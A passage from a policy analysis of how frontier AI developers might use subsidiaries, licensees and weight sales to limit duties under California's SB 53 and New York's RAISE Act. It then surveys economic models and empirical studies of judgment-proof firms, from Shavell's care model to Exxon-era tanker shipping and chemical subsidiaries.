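Parent would have a better chance of avoiding the obligations if Seller trained the model. Seller could hire the researchers and rent computers from Parent, while Parent described itself as a shareholder and supplier. The attorney general would then have to show that Parent "initiated" the training, perhaps by approving the budget or deciding what to build, but neither law defines that word.

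Parent sheds no safety obligations through Restructuring B in either state. Giving Reseller access through the API counts as deploying the model, so Parent must publish the transparency report. Reseller has no duties as a frontier developer, whatever brand it uses.

Restructuring D, the most promising one in the EU, mostly fails under these two states' laws. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A licence that forbids use in New York might keep the model outside the law as long as everybody obeys the licence. If Reseller sells the model there anyway, the law covers the model, and Parent is still the frontier developer because Reseller trained nothing. California's SB 53 isn't limited to developers based in the state, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests SB 53 may therefore apply outside California.

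### A buyer that did not train the model

The training rule is least satisfactory for C, in which Reseller owns weights that Parent trained. When Parent sells the weights, it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification and copying, which is how both laws define deployment. Parent must therefore publish a transparency report on the model at the sale if it hasn't already published one.

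Parent's duties after the sale depend partly on which models count as its own. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", and a large one must have a framework that applies to its own frontier models. Parent's duties continue if these are the models it trained, but a clean sale could end them if these are the models it owns or controls. In C, Parent still runs and improves the model under the licence, so a court would probably treat the model as Parent's.

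Suppose instead that Reseller takes the weights and runs the model on its own servers. Even if Parent still has to report incidents, the deadline runs from when Parent discovers the incident or, in New York, learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and Parent may never find out. New York's negotiators had agreed on an allowance for models modified by an unaffiliated company, but it isn't in S. 8828.

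Reseller has almost no obligations under either law. It can deploy the model to the public without a transparency report or a framework, and modify it without publishing anything new. If the model causes a death, Reseller doesn't have to report it, though it could do so through the channel New York must provide for the public. Reseller would become a frontier developer only if its own training met the compute test. Even then, it would be too small to count as a large frontier developer, so the main penalties would not apply.

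New York has two provisions that might help. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must file again whenever ownership of the model changes. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer, and former owners from the past five years. The statement need not name the model's buyer, but the office would learn that ownership had changed and could require more information, including who now had the model.

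The other provision imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. The law doesn't define a large frontier model. The attorney general or the office could argue that "any person" includes Reseller. But the penalty is for failing to file a statement that the section requires, and only large frontier developers have to file one. Reseller seems to have the stronger argument. If it lost, it would owe $365,000 a year, which is a lot for a company with €5 million in assets.

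Parent gains little from C, since it keeps its role while it runs the model. The gap matters more when a buyer actually takes over. If a developer goes bankrupt and a large technology company buys its weights, the buyer controls the model but has no duties as its developer, and the original developer, which does have those duties, may no longer exist. A group could create the same gap by having Seller train a model, transferring the weights to Parent and winding Seller up. To hold Parent responsible, a regulator would need to prove that Parent initiated the training or, in New York, that the two companies acted in concert.

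### The clauses that lawmakers dropped

Legislators in both states had considered stronger rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if two conditions were met:

- The affiliated companies had taken steps, in developing their corporate structure, to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
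- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

Without such a clause, courts rely on general company law to decide when an owner must pay. The clause would have required courts to impose liability once they found both conditions, as far as other law allowed. It would have been most useful where the developer was a thinly capitalised subsidiary, as when Seller does the training. It wouldn't have reached Reseller, which isn't affiliated with Parent. Parent could also have argued that it chose its structure for tax or financing reasons, and the attorney general would have needed internal documents to show that the purpose was to avoid liability.

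SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to another person in exchange for use of, or access to, the developer's products. If Parent had required Reseller to cover its penalties as a condition of using the API, that promise would have been void. But because the rule covered only those exchanges, it might not have applied to a company that took on the liability for a cash fee.

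New York's RAISE bill included both clauses, in nearly the same words, when its sponsors introduced it in March 2025. The New York State Senate's version of 3 June kept them, along with the rule that a full transfer of intellectual property rights also transfers the developer role. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates the next version to 10 June, two days before the Senate sent the bill to the Assembly. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped the clauses on corporate formalities and contracts but kept the transfer rule. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025.

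By then, the governor and the sponsors had agreed on further changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how lawmakers replaced much of the text with wording similar to California's. The changes also removed the transfer rule.

| Text | Disregards corporate formalities | Voids contracts that shift liability | Moves the role on a full transfer |
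|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE bill, 3 June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, replaced in March 2026 | No | No | No |

Unlike the current law, the dropped transfer rule would have given duties to a buyer that controlled the model. But it set no requirements for the buyer's assets or expertise, so a developer like Parent could have shed its role by selling everything to a company like Reseller, which the current text does not allow.

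The clause on corporate formalities would also matter less for state penalties now than in 2024, because the penalties have shrunk. SB 1047 allowed up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. If a euro is treated as a dollar, the first would have taken everything Seller owns. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953*, the original RAISE bill, halved the percentages but applied them to all of the developer's frontier models. By June 2025 the bill had fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, either of which Seller could pay. Seller's structure would hinder a state from collecting any one of these penalties only if its owners had first taken out most of the money.

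### Penalties and the motive to restructure

California can recover up to $1 million in penalties per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of California's law, SB 53, capped penalties at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Seller has $50 million in assets, enough to pay the maximum New York penalties for a first violation and 16 later ones, with $1 million left over. Parent takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A developer would have little reason to restructure just to avoid penalties of this size, since the legal work and running costs of another company could easily exceed the savings. However, the caps apply per violation, and neither law specifies how to count violations when a failure continues for months.

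Avoiding damages is a much stronger motive to restructure. Neither law limits claims under other laws, so people harmed by a model could still sue for negligence or product liability. If a court holds only Seller liable for the €2 billion accident, Parent avoids up to €1.95 billion. New York's law also expressly lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

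The safety duties could make those lawsuits easier to win. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it, and a victim's lawyer could use any departure from it as evidence of carelessness. Parent might therefore want another company to be the frontier developer even though the state penalties are trivial.

As in the EU, an order to stop offering the model would be much harder for the group to absorb than a penalty. The RAISE Act, as signed in 2025, let the attorney general ask a court for such orders and banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 replacement has neither provision, and SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only civil penalties for breaches of its safety duties. The attorneys general may have powers under other state laws, which both acts leave intact.

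### The AI LEAD Act and federal preemption

The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue for damages over harm from AI systems. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system (U.S. Congress, *S. 2937*, 2025). In restructuring C, Parent designed the model and Reseller owns it, so both could be developers if a court treated the model as part of an AI system.

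The bill would also let a victim recover from the deployer, the company that uses or operates the system, to the same extent as from the developer if the developer was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer could get out of the case if the developer was a party, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay any likely judgment, unless the deployer was itself at fault for modifying or misusing the system. A deployer that had to pay for the developer's failings could seek reimbursement from the developer, but would recover little if the developer was insolvent.

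This would give customers a reason to check a developer's finances. Suppose Seller is the developer and a large bank uses its model. If Seller can't pay for an accident, the victims could sue the bank, so before using the model the bank might insist on a guarantee from Parent or on insurance. But the rule passes the loss down the supply chain and doesn't make Parent liable merely because it owns Seller, although Parent might be liable as a developer or deployer itself. If Reseller is the only deployer, the victims gain at most another €5 million.

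The bill would also make any term in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if it unreasonably limits the developer's liability. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering their systems there. States could keep stronger protections, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order meant to curb state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and as of January 2026 Congress had not passed a law that displaced California's or New York's act.

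## Economic models of companies that cannot pay

When Parent leaves Seller to pay for an accident, the victims lose whatever Parent saves. One objection to restructuring is that this is unfair to them. Economists have worried more that a company has less reason to prevent an accident it couldn't pay for.

### How much a company spends on care

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company decides how much to spend on care, which means anything that makes an accident less likely. Call this spending x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra euro reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Under strict liability the company owes h however careful it was, but it can't pay more than its assets, y. A company that looks only at its average costs therefore chooses x to minimise

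x + p(x) · min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The formula appears in this compact form in Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*. Society bears the whole harm, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) · h. The company chooses that level only if its assets are at least as large as the harm.

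Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that the harm is €2 billion, as before, and that the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.05 · e^(−x/10) if the company spends x million euros on care. The probability is then 5% if the company spends nothing, and each €10 million of spending cuts the remaining probability by about 63%.

The company should keep spending until the last €1 million saves it only €1 million in expected payments. Setting the derivative of its costs to zero gives 0.005 · e^(−x/10) · min(y, h) = 1, and solving for x gives

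x = 10 · ln(min(y, h) / 200)

If min(y, h) is below 200, the formula gives a negative number, and the company spends nothing.

| Assets (€ million) | Spending on care | Accident probability | Company's expected payment | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Seller) | 0 | 5% | 2.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 5% | 10 | 100 |
| 500 | 9 | 2% | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1% | 10 | 20 |
| 2,000 or more | 23 | 0.5% | 10 | 10 |

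Seller's first €1 million of care would lower the accident probability by about half a percentage point. That reduction is worth nearly €10 million to a company with €2 billion at stake, but only about €240,000 to Seller, far less than it would spend. Spending on care becomes worthwhile only for a company with more than €200 million in assets, four times what Seller has.

A company that can pay in full has an expected cost of €33 million, with €23 million for care and €10 million for damages. If the group moves the liability to Seller, its expected cost falls to €2.5 million, a saving of €30.5 million. The victims' expected uncompensated loss rises from zero to €97.5 million. The victims' added loss is more than three times the group's saving because the restructuring makes accidents more common as well as changing who pays for them.

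The calculation is the same if Parent sets the safety budget, because an accident can cost Parent only the €50 million in Seller as long as limited liability holds.

Shavell also points out that such companies take on too many risky activities. Seller would gain from launching any model that earned it more than €2.5 million, although the expected harm is €100 million.

The sharp cutoff at €200 million comes from the formula for p(x), in which the first euro spent on care has a limited effect. In the 2005 paper, Shavell instead assumes that the first bit of care is enormously effective. Under that assumption, every company with any assets takes some care, but companies whose assets are less than the harm still take too little.

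### Negligence, and care that uses up the money

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than it should have. If courts set the standard at the efficient €23 million, a company that spends that much on care escapes liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell shows that some companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they could cause will therefore take full care.

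In the example, this happens once assets exceed about €736 million. A company with slightly more than that would spend only €13 million on care under strict liability, but the full €23 million under negligence. For a company with less, it is cheaper to be careless and risk losing everything. Seller would have to spend €23 million to avoid an expected payment of €2.5 million, so the negligence rule doesn't change its behaviour. The rule also depends on a court knowing what adequate care is, which is harder to determine for a frontier AI model than for a lorry.

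Shavell treats care as effort that leaves a company's assets untouched, but testing a model costs money, and money spent on care is no longer there for victims to collect. Beard showed in 1990 that this makes care cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, and that such a company could even spend too much on it. Suppose a company spends one euro on care and still has a 40% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. It would have lost that euro anyway in 40% of cases, so the euro effectively costs it 60 cents.

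With a 5% accident probability, the discount is only 5 cents per euro, and the asset level at which care becomes worthwhile falls from €200 million to €190 million. Seller still spends nothing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees that the effect would not help with rare catastrophes, and adds that it applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not less severe. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

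### Owners who choose how much the company can lose

Shavell's 1986 model takes a company's assets as given, but Parent decides how much money Seller has. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, studied a business that can shield its assets by borrowing. Their example was New York taxis in the 1990s. A medallion, the licence to operate a cab, was worth about $275,000, but accident victims who tried to seize one often found that its owner had already borrowed heavily against it. Some owners also split large fleets among companies with two or three medallions each.

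In a simplified version of the model, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value and brings in another $200. The business has a 20% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. Precautions that cost the entrepreneur $18 in effort cut this to 10%, which saves society $100 on average. The entrepreneur will take them only if a tenth of what he or she stands to lose is more than $18.

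| Arrangement | Owed to the lender | Entrepreneur's stake | Value of precautions to the entrepreneur | Takes precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender ranks ahead of victims, for $300 only | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Victims rank ahead of the lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Lender pays all harm the business can't | $389 | $111 | $11.10 | No |
| Lender ranks ahead of victims, with no limit | $500 | $0 | $0 | No |

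If no rule prevents it, the entrepreneur chooses the last arrangement, borrows against the future $200 as well, and takes that money out of the business, leaving victims nothing to collect. The obvious remedies stop this extra borrowing, but they also mean that lenders might lose money after an accident. Lenders therefore charge more interest, which leaves the entrepreneur with less to lose and so less reason to be careful. Che and Spier prefer a rule that lets lenders rank ahead of victims only up to the amount the business really needs, which is $300 in this example.

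They were building on Pitchford (1995). *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* found that making lenders fully liable for environmental damage could increase the number of accidents. Partial liability did better, as did an equivalent rule on how much of their own money owners must put in. These results are somewhat sensitive to the model's assumptions. Lewis and Sappington (2001), in a comment on the paper, gave the lender more ways to control the borrower, and Che and Spier report that some of Pitchford's main results no longer held. In a reply under the same title, Pitchford (2001) accepted that deep pockets and a lender's bargaining power weaken the perverse effect.

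In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman had proposed holding shareholders liable instead. They argued that limited liability has few if any advantages over unlimited liability when a company injures people who never agreed to deal with it. Each shareholder would owe a part of the unpaid damages in proportion to their shares. Hansmann and Kraakman also expected a group that wanted to escape such claims to set up more subsidiaries and put its riskiest activities in separate companies.

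Che and Spier object to making shareholders liable for much the same reason as they do for lenders. An outside investor who expects to pay for accidents will ask for a bigger share of the company, which leaves the person running it with less to lose. They think this gives some support to limited liability, but only for passive investors. They write that making shareholders liable may be desirable if the shareholders have enough control over what the company does. Similarly, they find that full lender liability produces the best level of care when the lender can accurately monitor the borrower's precautions.

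These arguments are a reason to spare from liability a bank that lends to Seller, or a pension fund with 1% of Parent's shares. They give Parent little protection, because it owns Seller, trains the model and runs the servers, and so can do more than monitor Seller's precautions. Since Parent is Seller's only shareholder, its proportionate share of the unpaid €1.95 billion is the whole sum. If Parent can pay it, the group again has €2 billion at stake and spends €23 million on care.

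Parent could also be the lender. Suppose it lends Seller €50 million, secured on everything Seller owns. After an accident, Parent would be repaid before the victims, who would lose the €50 million they could otherwise have shared. Insolvency law in some countries prevents this by ranking an owner's loan behind other claims. In this example the loan wouldn't affect safety, because Seller already spends nothing on safety.

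Making the owner liable may only shift the problem to the owner. Shavell cites work by Boyd and Ingberman in which companies that are liable for someone else's accidents reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose.

### LoPucki's prediction and White's reply

LoPucki (1996), in *The Death of Liability*, argued that almost any company could make itself judgment-proof and that most soon would. Earlier writers had concentrated on corporate groups that put their dangerous activities in a separate company. LoPucki thought they had missed the more powerful strategy of leaving the dangerous activity where it is and moving the assets out.

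To show how far this could go, LoPucki imagined a "Zero-Asset Exxon". The oil company sells everything it owns to companies that outside investors control, and pays the proceeds to its shareholders as dividends. It keeps the right to use the assets in return for regular payments, so its operations don't change. Anyone who wins a judgment against it finds nothing to collect. A court would have trouble treating the buyers as part of Exxon, because they have different owners.

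Restructuring C looks like a small version of this, since Parent sells the weights and licenses them back. The sale gained Parent little under the AI statutes, which don't depend on ownership. As described, it also wouldn't protect Parent's assets from damages claims, because Reseller pays in instalments and victims could go after the money it still owes Parent. To put the value of the weights out of their reach, Parent would have to find a buyer with cash and then pay the cash out to its own shareholders.

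LoPucki believed that cost, custom and public opinion had kept large companies from making themselves unable to pay judgments, and that computers were removing the cost barrier by making the necessary records cheap to keep. Competition would then force reluctant companies to follow. LoPucki considered several drastic remedies, including unlimited shareholder liability, but thought companies would find ways around each. Requiring everyone who engages in risky activity to have modest assets or insurance might preserve liability, but only "as a ghost of its former self".

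In *Corporate judgment proofing*, White accepted that these devices existed and that debtors had hidden assets for centuries, but disputed LoPucki's claim that American businesses were increasingly using the devices. White tested that claim against Compustat, a database of financial information on almost all American public companies, and concluded from the companies' secured debt, ratios of assets to liabilities and insurance that LoPucki's story was "fictional". White also thought that judgment-proofing was unlikely ever to become a serious problem in the United States.

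Later evidence on borrowing also fits White's view better. Rajan and co-authors found that the secured share of American corporate bonds issued fell from 98.5% in 1900 to about half in the 1970s and less than 5% in the early 2000s. But these figures are weak evidence about asset sales and the use of subsidiaries, which LoPucki had expected large companies to rely on.

Thirty years later, liability has not died, so White seems to have been right about large companies in general. But White's argument doesn't apply very well to AI. It relies partly on ordinary accident claims being too small to be worth escaping, which leaves mass injuries and large statutory liabilities as the real concern, and a €2 billion AI accident would belong in that category. White also set private companies aside because few of them could do enough damage to create a significant social problem, but a privately held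 frontier developer could well do that much damage.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

In the 2005 paper, Shavell compares two kinds of financial responsibility requirement. One sets a minimum amount of assets, and the other lets a company make up any shortfall with liability insurance. Few judgment-proof companies would buy that insurance voluntarily. If Seller is careful, care and full cover together cost it €33 million and protect it from an expected loss of only €2.5 million.

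A minimum asset rule keeps out the companies with the least to lose, which would also take the least care. But the rule does harm when it keeps out a company whose work is worth more than the damage it is expected to cause. Suppose a startup with €300 million would spend about €4 million on care and cause about €67 million in expected harm. If its model is worth €150 million, the public is better off with the model, but a €2 billion asset requirement would stop the startup unless it could raise the other €1.7 billion. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best requirement is always below the full harm.

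There is less reason to be lenient with a subsidiary like Seller, because its owner can put in more money. Shavell notes that requirements should be higher when companies can raise their assets. The rule would also have to stop Parent from withdrawing the money once Seller had its permission.

How well compulsory insurance works depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful a company is. If it can, it can set the premium accordingly. Full cover for Seller would cost about €10 million if Seller spent €23 million on care, and €100 million if it spent nothing, so Seller would choose to be careful. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement, because it improves the behaviour of companies that an asset rule would either exclude or leave unchanged.

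Insurance can make accidents more likely if the insurer can't observe how much care a company takes. Suppose a company has €1 billion in assets and would spend €16.1 million on care without insurance. If the law makes it insure the full €2 billion, it no longer loses anything in an accident, and its premium doesn't reward caution. It stops spending on care, and the accident probability rises from 1% to 5%. Most of the laws Shavell examined are milder and let a company count its own assets towards the required total. The company then still risks losing the assets it has left after paying the premium, and its spending on care falls only to €16.0 million.

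Shavell also gives an example in which this small loss of incentive is decisive. People with assets of 50 can cut the probability of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10% by taking care that costs them 2.49. The benefit to them is 5% of 50, or 2.5, so care is barely worthwhile. Paying almost any insurance premium would make them stop taking care, so a plain asset requirement works better. The example is contrived, but it shows that neither rule is always best when insurers can't see what a company is doing.

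Compulsory insurance would remove much of the reason to use Seller, even if the insurer couldn't observe care. Full cover would then cost €100 million, twice Seller's assets. Parent could pay the premium for Seller, but it would be cheaper for Parent to take on the liability itself, at an expected cost of €33 million. If the insurer could observe care, using Seller would also cost the group €33 million, so the restructuring would save nothing. This assumes that an insurer would cover a €2 billion AI accident at a fair price, a question for the later section on rules.

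Shavell would not apply such requirements everywhere. When a company's victims are its own customers and understand the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous product, which already gives the company a reason to make it safer. A bank that buys access to Seller's model might understand the risk well enough to do this, but people whose hospital is shut down by someone else's use of the model could not.

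### Penalties that poverty does not limit

Raising damages or fines above what Seller owns has no further effect on it. Che and Spier make a similar point about punitive damages, the extra damages some courts award to punish a defendant. Punitive damages take nothing more from a bankrupt company, and they give solvent companies another reason to hide their assets.

An order to withdraw the model, by contrast, puts the whole group's future profits at risk. Suppose a serious accident would lead the European Commission to order the model off the market, and this would cost the group €500 million in profits. Parent would then stand to lose €550 million. Although Seller would be as poor as before, Parent would spend about €10 million on care, and the accident probability would fall from 5% to 1.8%.

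This is a large improvement, but the amount at stake depends on how profitable the model is, not how dangerous. An order would do little to deter the maker of a dangerous model that earned almost nothing. It would also be much less effective if the group could sell a slightly different model through another subsidiary, or if people had already downloaded the weights. California's and New York's AI laws don't provide for such orders.

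Regulators can also act before an accident by requiring certain precautions as a condition of doing business. Shavell thinks this directly addresses the lack of care, but it works only as well as the regulator understands which precautions are needed. A company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it can be expected to cause, so it may take on projects whose benefits don't justify their risks.

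Managers can also be penalized personally. A damages award against a manager can collect no more than that person's wealth, which will be far less than €2 billion, but losing a house may matter more to a manager than a subsidiary's bankruptcy does. The deterrent is weaker if the company reimburses the manager or buys insurance, though some legal systems forbid insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. Prison doesn't depend on anyone's assets, and Shavell accepts that it could deter people with little to lose financially, but it is expensive for society.

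Such a law has to target the right managers. If Parent's executives decide how to train and test the model, threatening Seller's directors puts pressure on people who have little control over those decisions. They could resign, but Parent could then replace them with others willing to take the risk for a salary.

### Large AI developers

Even a large company is judgment-proof if it can cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell's example in 1986 was an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Suppose Parent could pay €20 billion, but its model could cause an accident costing €200 billion. With the same formula for p(x), Parent would spend €46 million on care when it ought to spend €69 million. The accident probability would be 0.05% instead of 0.005%, and the expected harm would again be €100 million instead of €10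 million.

Making Parent pay for Seller's accidents would therefore fix the incentives for a €2 billion accident but not for a €200 billion one. A developer may also be unable to pay victims as much as its market value. Much of that value depends on investors' confidence in future profits, which could vanish on the day of the accident.

The problem is more familiar among small companies that build on AI models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes young firms that sell automated legal advice to thousands of people. Even without any restructuring, such a firm's assets might cover only a small fraction of the losses from a systematic error, which could harm many customers at once.

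The figures in these examples are not forecasts, because nobody knows the probability of a €2 billion AI accident or how much an extra €10 million of testing would reduce it. The formulas also assume that victims always win when they should. If they could prove their case only half the time, even a company with €2 billion would spend €16 million on care instead of €23 million. It can be very hard to prove which model helped with a cyberattack and whether better testing would have stopped it, so rich developers may be under-deterred as well.

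Other omissions make the models too pessimistic. Parent has a reputation to protect, and customers might leave it after an accident whichever subsidiary was legally responsible. Like a withdrawal order, this gives Parent more to lose than Seller's €50 million. Restructuring B would weaken this protection if customers knew only Reseller's name. Competition may instead make the models too optimistic. Trout argues that, regardless of their assets, frontier developers divide their research spending badly because they are racing for market share, and that their founders tend to be overconfident.

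Che and Spier studied borrowing and left to future research the case of a company that splits itself up. Their model and Shavell's give good reasons to expect a subsidiary with little to lose to take less care, but measuring the size of the effect requires data on real firms.

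## Studies of how firms behave when liability is limited

Most of the evidence on real firms comes from pollution in the United States, where cleaning up a toxic site can bankrupt the company that polluted it. Since 1987, plants above a minimum size in certain industries have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the ground, air and water. The EPA collects these figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers have used records like these to study whether companies move dangerous work out of reach of lawsuits, and whether owners who are safe from lawsuits let their subsidiaries pollute more.

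### Moving dangerous work to other companies

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied harms that take years to appear, such as diseases workers develop long after exposure to a chemical. The delay gives a company time to escape the claims, and the damages are large enough to make that worthwhile. The company can outsource the hazardous work to a small firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

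Ringleb and Wiggins analysed how many small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980 because liability rules had changed in the early 1970s. They linked the change to substantially more small corporations in risky sectors. In *Liability and Organizational Choice*, Brooks (2002) quotes their estimate that the wish to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20%.

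That is a surprisingly large effect, but counting new firms is an indirect way to measure it, because small firms can multiply even if no large company gives up a hazardous process. In a model by Hamilton (2000), for example, higher product liability tends to draw small, high-cost firms into imperfectly competitive markets when average damage rises with industry output.

Some narrower studies that Brooks cites are consistent with Ringleb and Wiggins's findings. Barney and colleagues found that firms facing liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource parts of production. Rebitzer found that large petrochemical companies commonly hired contractors to train and supervise some workers, although the companies were often better placed to do it themselves.

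Brooks's study found the opposite. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress sharply raised the liability of tanker owners and operators, and most coastal states set no limit on it. People in the industry predicted that the big oil companies would leave shipping to owners with a single rusting ship and nothing to lose. Brooks tested this with Army Corps of Engineers records of who carried crude oil between American ports. The "majors" are about 20 of the largest oil companies, including their shipping subsidiaries.

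| Year | Crude carried by the majors (million tons) | Majors' share of crude shipments | Majors' share of US tanker capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 109.5 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1991 | 110.3 | 64.4% | 31% |
| 1993 | 99.4 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 85.5 | 66.7% | 42% |

In a single year, the majors more than doubled the amount they carried. Brooks used Britain as a comparison because its liability rules had resembled the American ones and did not change. The majors' domestic shipments in Britain rose 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. The majors also carried more gasoline and heating oil in the United States after the law changed. Independent carriers mostly stayed in the American market and didn't raise their prices for long, so the majors apparently could have kept using them.

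The speed of the change is a reason for caution. Congress did not pass the law until August 1990, and the majors' share of the tanker fleet barely moved until 1993. The majors could have begun early and leased the ships, but a change in how companies reported their voyages might produce the same jump. Brooks got similar results with other lists of large companies, so the choice of firms does not explain the jump, but a problem in the records still could. Alaskan oil made up about 65% of the shipments, so a few companies' decisions about one route could account for much of the result.

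Brooks explains the result with an example in which an oil company can ship its oil itself or hire a carrier with assets of 500. An accident costs 1,000. Careful shipping costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while careless shipping costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. The company would be careful if it shipped the oil itself, but the carrier, which has less to lose, would be careless. If the company never has to pay what the carrier can't, hiring the carrier raises their joint profit from 79 to 86. If the chance of having to cover that shortfall exceeds 70%, the company does better to ship the oil itself.

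When the cost of an accident doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore discourage outsourcing, as long as the company might have to answer for its contractor. Even if no court holds it liable, customers may blame a well-known company for a spill of its oil, whoever owned the ship. Brooks notes that, according to Exxon's insurers, the company spent $2 billion to protect its image after the accident. A Chevron representative told Brooks that the company thought managing its own shipping was the best way to limit the risk of liability.

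However, many of the majors did restructure by moving their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that didn't reveal the parent. Exxon's became Sea-River, although Exxon denied that it had changed the name to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. The figures count subsidiaries as part of the majors, so they can't show whether this made anyone less careful. In terms of the running example, the oil companies avoided restructuring B, which relies on an independent firm, but many did something close to A.

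Some shipowners also postponed a new legal requirement by changing who was named as the operator. The 1990 law raised the assets or insurance that tanker operators had to show, but delayed the increase for those who already held a certificate. An owner who named a new operator could apply again under the old rules and gain another three years, which the Coast Guard had not expected. Applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994, and a single application could cover a whole fleet.

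In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found that firms facing a risk of large liabilities tended to buy other businesses. This is the reverse of judgment-proofing, since a company that acquires assets gives victims more to collect. The growth was related to how much of the company's stock its managers held, among other things, so the managers may have been protecting themselves more than the shareholders.

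Chemical companies keep much of their work with toxic chemicals inside the group but separated from the parent by layers of subsidiaries. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, examined 7,400 American sites belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups with headquarters in the United States, and counted the layers between each site and its parent. Dow Chemical, for instance, had 33 American subsidiaries in five layers. Sites further down were more likely to handle toxic chemicals in reportable amounts, and the pattern was stronger in states with stricter environmental enforcement and higher environmental spending.

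Their map of the groups covers only 2013, so it doesn't show companies moving plants down into subsidiaries in response to stricter rules. A group that buys a chemical company and leaves it as a subsidiary would produce the same pattern without planning to avoid liability. Such acquisitions don't explain the link with strict states as easily, though that link could reflect differences in industry between states.

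### Pollution by protected subsidiaries

Grant and Jones (2003), in *Are Subsidiaries More Prone to Pollute?*, noted that some scholars feared subsidiaries were under less pressure to limit pollution, but nobody had examined their environmental performance. They used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare emission rates at subsidiaries with those at other chemical plants. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because if corporate groups put their dirtiest processes in subsidiaries, those plants could pollute more even with equally careful managers.

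Lee and Bansal's second analysis also cannot separate the effect of legal protection from the choice of what to put in a subsidiary. They followed 1,186 industrial plants from 2010 to 2019 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, one extra layer between plant and parent was associated with toxic emissions that were 39% higher. Lee and Bansal suggest that parents may also spend less on improving plants many layers below them. To isolate the effect of legal protection, researchers need a case in which the protection changed and the plants stayed where they were.

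*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that narrowed parent companies' liability for cleaning up their subsidiaries' toxic sites. Before the decision, appeals courts in different regions applied different rules. In regions with about half the plants studied, a parent could be liable because it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. Courts in the other regions already required grounds for piercing the corporate veil before holding a parent liable. The decision therefore gave parents much more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

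Akey and Appel used EPA data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared changes in ground pollution at plants in the two sets of regions, mainly between plants with the same parent and between plants using the same chemical. Ground pollution rose 5–9% more where parents had gained protection. Where the parent was publicly traded, the increase was about 17%.

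Several details support the explanation that liability caused the increase:

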